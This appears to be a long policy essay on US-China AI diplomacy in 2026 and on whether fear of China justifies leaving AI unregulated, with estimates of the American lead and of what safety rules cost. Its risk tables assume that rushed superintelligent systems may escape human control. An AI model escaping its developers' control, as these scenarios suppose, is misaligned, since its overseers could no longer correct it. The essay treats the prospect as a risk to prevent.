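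China has already accepted some limits on how it uses AI. In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is probably the best precedent for an agreement between the two countries about a catastrophic AI risk, but it is a poor one for a slowdown, because neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. Neither had to give up anything in the AI race to make the promise, and they created no way to check that it was being kept.

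According to Bessent, Xi and Trump went further at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. He told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred term for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two have yet to decide which actions count as major.

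A limit of this kind could put China at a disadvantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, and waiting for a human takes time. If China put the promise in writing and accepted some way of checking it, that would be modest evidence that it can trade an advantage for safety. So far the only evidence is one American official's description of a conversation.

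### The September summit and the talks that followed

The first formal AI dialogue under the current arrangement took place shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and Bessent held it in New York as part of their eighth round of trade talks, China's commerce ministry announced in a September 24 briefing reported by CCTV News. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted the contrast with Trump's public rejection of guardrails at the time.

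According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency, the two countries agreed at the summit to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the two AI agreements were part of an eight-point consensus that also covered a $30 billion tariff arrangement. The White House described the AI agreements in similar terms but called the technology "super intelligence" and claimed that the leaders had agreed on the phrase. The Chinese foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American side's wording.

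Neither government announced an agreement to slow down. The dialogue commits them to talk, and the channel would help them deal with an accident once it had begun. McGuire thinks the relationship may not allow much more than these limited results, though he considers the talks useful for building confidence.

The channel would address a real danger. If an AI agent broke into Chinese infrastructure from an American company's servers, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government. Christopher LaRoche writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered such an attack. The two sides would also need to decide what counts as an incident. Chan expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

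Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and that they would probably need technical staff to run the system. China is arguably closer to meeting the first condition because it has a national requirement to report serious cybersecurity incidents, while in the United States only a few states require AI incidents to be reported. Triolo said the channel could still be useful in tense periods, but its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

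Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi were going to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". An NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), notes that this was a new position for a president who had argued that regulation would help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. In an NBC interview, he had called them "minimum guardrails" and acknowledged that he and Xi had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree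 on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Trump was not proposing a slowdown. In Shenzhen he also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence, and in Washington he repeated that whoever wins the technology wins. His administration had also added to the pressure on Chinese developers three days before the meeting, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Some of these companies use such chips by renting computing power in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

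Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. That describes American policy fairly and resembles what Chinese commentators disliked in Amodei's essay. Beijing protested against the chip rule but kept talking about AI safety, so it is willing to cooperate to some extent while the controls remain. It could still demand changes to them before agreeing to slow down.

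The next round of the AI dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed November 27 for that round and were preparing it within the framework of their trade talks. It is unclear whether the round took place or what it produced. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Linking the AI dialogue to the trade talks helps because the negotiators already know each other and meet often. But it also means that disputes over chips and minerals could disrupt the dialogue, and the trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027.

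### What would test the claim

In September, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a slowdown, so Beijing has never had to respond to a US government that wanted one. Its responses to smaller or less equal proposals are the closest available evidence of what it would do.

| Proposal | What China would give up | Chinese response by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Nothing it was known to want | Agreed in 2024 |
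| Channel for AI incidents | Some secrecy about accidents | Agreed, with details to follow |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Possibly some speed in battle | Agreed, by Bessent's account |
| Pacing within the American lead, with tighter chip controls | Its best chance of catching up | Criticised by the foreign ministry; called containment in state media |
| Equal limits on development that both sides can check | The chance to pull ahead | The United States has not offered them |

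China has agreed to the proposals that would slow its developers little or not at all. The one that would have slowed them a lot was also unfair from China's point of view, so it is impossible to tell whether China objected to the slowdown or the unfairness. Its response to a similar proposal without the unfairness would help show which it was.

Such an offer would have to come from the American government, since China's government has no reason to treat a company's essay as a commitment. It would apply the same limit to both countries and would not depend on China accepting new export controls. The United States could also make its own limit conditional, for example through a law that would lapse after six months unless China had adopted an equivalent. Such a law would show China's government that the offer was real. It would also answer Johnson's fear of an open-ended American moratorium,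 because the United States would lose at most six months if China refused.

The limit could start with the release of models, which is easier to regulate than research. Abiri, the law professor who criticised the "Regulation Sacrifice", argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin on November 24 that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could agree to bar companies from releasing models above a certain capability until the models pass tests for loss of control and for helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Beijing could build such a rule on its filing system for chatbots, though it would have to extend the system to open-weight models. Washington would need a new federal law.

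Outsiders could check a limit on releases fairly easily, because a breach would be visible within days. A limit on training would be much harder to verify, because a laboratory could keep the new model secret. Inspectors would need to know where each country's advanced chips are and what the largest data centres are running. They could also interview staff and compare a company's records with its electricity use. But better training methods can produce a stronger model with the same chips, so an inspector who counted only hardware could miss a breach.

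Export controls make this kind of verification harder. An honest Chinese list of advanced chips would include smuggled ones, and American investigators could use it to find the sellers. Beijing would probably refuse to provide the list unless Washington promised not to use it that way. American companies, which have already accused Chinese developers of copying their models, would also have to open their data centres to inspection.

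If Beijing turned down an equal and verifiable limit without a counteroffer, that would be strong evidence for the reciprocity version. If it demanded some relief from chip controls in return, the evidence would be more ambiguous, since the demand could be ordinary bargaining or a polite refusal. Acceptance would be good evidence against the claim only if China then let inspectors in and held back a model that one of its companies wanted to release.

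Smaller tests may come sooner. If an agent built by Alibaba or Moonshot broke into an American company's network, Beijing would have to decide whether to warn the United States through the new channel. Kendra Schaefer expects it to close itself off. A prompt and accurate warning would suggest she is too pessimistic and give American negotiators some reason to believe what China told them about its data centres.

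## Whether the case against regulation follows

It does not follow that the United States should leave AI unregulated, even if the critics are right that Chinese officials disregard catastrophic risk, that Chinese companies do no serious safety testing, and that neither would slow down without a binding agreement. An American measure would also have to delay AI development enough to threaten the American lead, and losing that lead would have to do more harm than the measure could prevent. Whether both conditions hold may differ for a duty to publish test results, a long pause that only American companies observe, and a slowdown that both countries accept and verify.

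### What a safety rule costs in days

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the safety rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill with similar requirements (*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Astral Codex Ten).

Alexander first estimated the cost of testing for dangerous capabilities. He put METR's annual budget at $5 million and that of Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, at $15 million. He estimated that a company like OpenAI, paying higher salaries, would spend $25 million on similar work. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most about 0.1 percent. But people who worked at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 percent overall. He added perhaps another 1 percent for later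 requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

These percentages can be converted into time. Suppose the computing power used to train the best models grows fivefold a year, and a rule takes away 2 percent of it. The delay is the time that growth needs to make up the loss:

delay = ln(1/0.98) ÷ ln 5 = 0.0202 ÷ 1.609 = 0.0126 years

If computing power grows fivefold a year, having 2 percent less of it puts a developer between four and five days behind. With threefold growth, the delay would be about a week. The delay doesn't build up over time, because a developer that always has 2 percent less computing power stays the same few days behind where it would have been. A rule that slowed the growth itself, say from fivefold to 4.5-fold a year, would be much worse, because it would add another 24 days of delay every year.

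Alexander's figures are rough. If a training run cost $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same tests would add 1 percent to the cost, before any other expenses. For a company that spent $100 million on training, they would add 25 percent, which is a good reason for the state laws to impose their main duties only on large developers. The overall figure of 1 percent comes from informal conversations, and Alexander considers the possibility that it is ten times too low. A rule that took 10 percent of computing power would set developers back about 24 days. Ten such rules, each taking a tenth of what remained, would set them back nearly eight months. His conclusion therefore holds for a few light rules but not for an unlimited number.

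Measuring computing power also leaves out waiting time, such as the 30 days in Trump's testing order or the 90 in the version he cancelled. A company can keep training its next model while it waits, and can use the finished one internally, so a 90-day wait slows development by less than 90 days. But it could still delay revenue, and access for customers and military users, by the full 90 days.

### How many months ahead the United States is

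Alexander believed that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that safety rules would reduce this to about 9.8 times. At fivefold annual growth, a tenfold advantage equals a lead of about 17 months. The lead is much smaller by most measurements of the models themselves.

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap is the time Chinese developers take to match an overall score that an American model has already reached, so it depends heavily on when companies release models. A Qwen model from July 2025 scored about 145, three or four months after the best American models had reached that level. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly lower that December, about eight months after the best American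 models had reached 145.

The US government's CAISI also estimated a lag of eight months, but for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Digital Today, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and found that V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

The newest figures are summaries of expert opinion. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, September 2026) reported that Western experts generally put the American lead in top models at around six months. In November, Dan Wang put the top American laboratories six to nine months ahead in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. He also put American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's, which would amount to a lead of 14 or 15 months at fivefold annual growth. Chinese developers seem to make up a good part of that disadvantage, perhaps by learning from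 American models or copying them.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, led to a far lower estimate. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline. It cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. K3 trailed only the two newest American models in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government institutes, found it significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber tests. A model can apparently be close to the frontier in general rankings but well behind in a skill that matters for national security.

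Wilkins makes clear in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race* that the 2.7 percent lead Chinese state media quoted from Stanford is a difference in Arena scores in March 2026. Arena ranks models by users' votes, and the percentage does not show how long China would need to close the gap.

Even the conversion from index points to months is uncertain. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Counting models from all countries, Epoch also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal about seven months, but Epoch puts the lag at four. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* why such figures can differ. Because models are released at intervals, an analyst can compare a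 trailing model with the nearest frontier model above or below it, or compare smoothed trends.

Six months is a reasonable central estimate of the American lead. The table is based on the assumptions that China keeps going at full speed and that each day of American delay shortens the lead by a day, which exaggerates how much of the lead would be lost by waiting before release.

| American measure | Delay | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a six-month lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
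|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that takes 2 percent of computing power | 4.6 days | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Rule that takes 10 percent | 24 days | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| 30-day wait before release | 30 days | 25% | 16% | 12% |
| 90-day wait before release | 90 days | 74% | 49% | 37% |
| Six-month pause | 183 days | 150% | 100% | 75% |

If the lead were only two weeks, the 2 percent rule would use up about a third of it. But the next major release could reverse a two-week lead whether or not Congress passed the rule.

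Abiri argues that no lead won by deregulation would last, because AI capabilities spread quickly. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. That gap is another difference in scores, and Epoch's average of seven months gives less reason to think the lead has vanished. His point also counts against a long pause, which could easily use up a short lead.

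### Light rules, long pauses and mutual limits

The case against transparency and testing rules is weak even if China neglects safety completely, because a delay of four or five days would rarely decide who leads. Alexander thinks such rules might help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, a rule that causes a 4.6-day delay would make up for it by lowering the chance of such a theft by about 2.5 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but SB 53 may not achieve it, because it requires disclosure and does not set a security standard.

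Chip sales affect the American lead far more than safety rules do. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. Falling from ten times to twice is a fivefold loss, equal to a year of growth, or about 80 times the delay from the 2 percent rule. These forecasts covered only one year's additions, and Chinese companies have since ordered few of the chips they may buy. Still, anyone concerned mainly with the American lead should worry about chip sales long before safety tests. Alexander notes that David Sacks, a leading opponent of safety rules, worked to loosen the chip controls.

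Chinese neglect of AI safety would make some American rules more useful. Abiri lists screening DNA orders among the protections that deregulation would weaken. If a careless Chinese company released a model that could help design a virus, an American requirement that DNA suppliers check their orders would protect Americans whichever model the attacker used, and it would take no computing power from American developers.

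The China argument has more force against broad rules on the everyday use of AI than against safety tests for a few large developers. Alexander's example is Colorado's original 2024 law, which the state has since replaced. It required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI for decisions to assess the risk of discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. He thinks such duties could discourage small organisations from using AI at all. That would reduce the use of AI rather than the supply of computing power, and he considers China strongest in putting AI to work in factories and services. A full assessment would also have to count the discrimination prevented.

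The argument is much stronger against a long pause by the United States alone. A six-month pause would use up the whole lead on the central estimate, and a one-year pause would be longer than every estimate above except the longest gap Epoch has recorded. The loss might be smaller, because American companies that kept building data centres during a six-month pause could resume with more than twice their earlier computing power, and Chinese developers would have had fewer new American models to copy. It might also be larger, because investors could stop funding data centres and researchers could move abroad.

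A lost lead might also be impossible to regain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI systems to take over AI research, after which the leader would improve faster than anyone else and the gap would keep growing. If they are right, a six-month pause at the wrong moment could give China a permanent advantage. But few people propose pausing without China. Even Pause AI, which Alexander calls the most extreme group of its kind, mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign.

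Most of the argument does not apply to a mutual, verified slowdown, because China would be under the same limit. Chinese carelessness would then be a reason to want the agreement, since the agreement would restrain the developers Americans trust least. The remaining danger is that China would cheat. If the United States had a six-month lead and inspectors could detect secret training within three months, China would close half the gap before American companies resumed work. If detection took nine months, China could pull ahead before they resumed. Good inspections and a large lead can therefore partly substitute for each other.

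In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that limits on development could last, because better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Inspectors would then find it hard to enforce such limits by counting hardware. This is a serious objection to relying on a treaty permanently, but a treaty that held for several years could still give researchers time to make AI systems safer.

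### Dominance and loss of control

Whether Chinese carelessness is a reason for the United States to move fast depends on which disaster one fears. Supporters of the dominance doctrine fear that a rival will build superintelligence first and use it to overpower everyone else. Amadori and colleagues contrast this with the extinction doctrine, whose supporters expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence no matter who builds it. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance, but disagree about whether its operators could control it.

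Suppose, for illustration, that China races carelessly whatever the United States does. American developers have a 90 percent chance of building superintelligence first if they race too, and a 70 percent chance if they take more care. A rushed system from either country has a 40 percent chance of escaping control, compared with 10 percent for a carefully built American one.

| American choice | Chance of disaster if the danger is Chinese dominance | Chance of disaster if the danger is loss of control |
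|---|---|---|
| Race | 10% | 40% |
| Take more care | 30% | 19% |

If the danger is Chinese dominance, the United States should race, because disaster happens whenever China finishes first. If the danger is loss of control, racing leaves a 40 percent risk whoever wins, because both systems are rushed. If the United States takes more care, the total risk is 19 percent, made up of 7 percent from an American system (a 70 percent chance of finishing first times a 10 percent risk) and 12 percent from a Chinese one (30 percent times 40 percent). Most of that risk comes from Chinese carelessness, but racing to prevent it would mostly replace a dangerous Chinese system with an equally dangerous American one.

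Different numbers can reverse the second result. If a Chinese system had a 60 percent chance of escaping, and caution cut the American chance of finishing first to 30 percent, the risk of an escape would be 42 percent with racing and 45 percent with caution. So a rival's carelessness can justify speed even when the danger is loss of control, but only if its systems are much more dangerous than rushed American ones and caution loses most of the American lead. A testing rule that adds five days would not lose most of the lead.

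Many people fear both disasters. If they weigh the two equally, racing in the original example carries a 46 percent risk and caution 37 percent. But if the extra care reduced the American system's chance of escape only from 40 to 35 percent, caution would be the worse choice, with a risk of about 55 percent. The belief that a few more months would do little for safety is therefore a much better argument for speed than the belief that China is careless.

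The table also leaves out war, which Rendall and colleagues discuss as a risk alongside being overtaken and losing control. They warn that a race could encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and make it harder for each side to judge the other's strength. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war. They also see reasons to doubt that war would follow, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But any risk of war would count against racing in both columns.

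There is still a safety argument for racing. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" some of it to do more safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the American government would prioritise safety, and they see little sign that Trump's administration would. A lead makes the world safer in this way only if someone is willing to give up some of it, and a politician who rejects every slowdown because China might catch up is not willing to do so.

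If the worry is that China will lose control of its own systems, American researchers could also address it more directly by publishing ways to prevent loss of control. No country gains when its rival loses control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Some of the published methods might also make Chinese models more useful, and careless companies might ignore them, but sharing them would disadvantage the United States less than a pause would.

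### Whether China's progress shows that regulation is harmless

Some supporters of regulation draw the opposite lesson from China. They conclude that regulation does no harm, because Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones under heavy rules. Sheehan provides the facts behind this argument but does not draw that conclusion. When China's rules on generative AI took effect in mid-2023, its best models were far behind and the gap seemed likely to widen, but by early 2025 DeepSeek had shaken Silicon Valley.

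The rules still delayed releases and led some companies to give up on generative AI. Those companies are easy to overlook because a company that abandoned chatbots in 2023 does not appear in a 2026 ranking of the best chatbots. DeepSeek's success shows that a strong company could survive the rules, but it does not show how many others might have succeeded without them.

Nobody knows how Chinese AI would have developed with lighter rules, because other factors also affected its progress. The US government was restricting chip sales, which held Chinese companies back, while progress by American developers gave them techniques to learn from and models to copy. The rules could have delayed Chinese companies by several months, and their engineering talent or the example of American models could have later made up the time.

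China's rules mainly control what chatbots tell the public, so a Chinese company could train as powerful a model as its chips allowed while its chatbot waited for approval. The rules therefore somewhat ease the worry that China would pull ahead if other countries required tests before release, but they do very little to ease that worry about a pause in training.

Abiri makes the bolder claim that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. He says clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules. One review he cites concluded more mildly that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technologies. Small effects are easier to believe than a general benefit, and they would be enough to refute the claim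 that any regulation lets China win the race.

China's experience refutes the idea that burdensome AI rules must cripple an industry. But it is a single case, so it can't show how much a different rule would cost in a different country.

### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei would let American companies slow down as long as they stayed ahead, so someone would have to decide how large a lead is enough. Qian tried to get a number in Washington and failed. She concludes that in practice the answer is always "the larger, the better", and warns that "get ahead first" could then become a permanent argument against slowing down.

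Qian attributes concern about China's position in AI more to anxiety than to measurement. When American models are ahead, people can point to another Chinese advantage, such as talent, electricity or data, but she argues that these matter little for a temporary slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the extra power for AI without advanced chips and memory. Companies in both countries train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. She thinks people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and generalize from a few examples.

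Supporters of a larger lead can reasonably reply that they want a margin for error, because estimates of the lead differ by months, theft could erase much of it overnight, and a mistake might be impossible to undo. The lack of an agreed number does not prove that nobody would ever accept one.

But supporters could then say in advance how large a lead they would require. Someone who wanted a three-month slowdown, and allowed another three months for errors in measurement, would need a measured lead of six months. The United States has about that much now on most estimates, though this leaves no margin for theft. A politician who thought six months too little could say whether nine or twelve would be enough, and which measure should count. Otherwise voters cannot tell whether the politician is setting a condition for slowing down or refusing to slow down at all. Light rules don't raise this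 problem, because even the shortest lead Epoch has recorded is more than 20 times the delay from the 2 percent rule.

### Whether the race story creates the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, think China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe this story, even if it isn't racing now. American politicians would then cite China's response as proof that they had been right.

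Alexander gives some support to the first part of this. Drawing mostly on private conversations, he describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which Beijing accepts a lag of a year or two in models while it builds its own chip industry and applies AI throughout the economy. He reasons that a government expecting superintelligence soon would not be so relaxed about coming second. He also thinks American safety rules could help Chinese safety advocates in domestic debates, so the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh fears could work in reverse.

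One reply is that Beijing responds to more than American talk. Chinese leaders can see the chip controls, the spending on data centres and the military uses of AI, and would have reason to compete even if no American politician mentioned a race. Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as accepting that AI might at some point let whoever is ahead stay ahead indefinitely. If Chinese officials come to believe that, they will have a reason to race whatever Americans say.

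Even if the story of an AI race between the US and China helped to start that race, it could be true by now. If Chinese companies are trying to overtake American ones in 2026, Congress cannot use the origin of the story to predict how they would respond to an American pause. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is more useful as a warning about the harm the rhetoric can do. A senator can oppose a six-month pause by pointing to a six-month lead, without telling Beijing that whoever wins AI wins everything.
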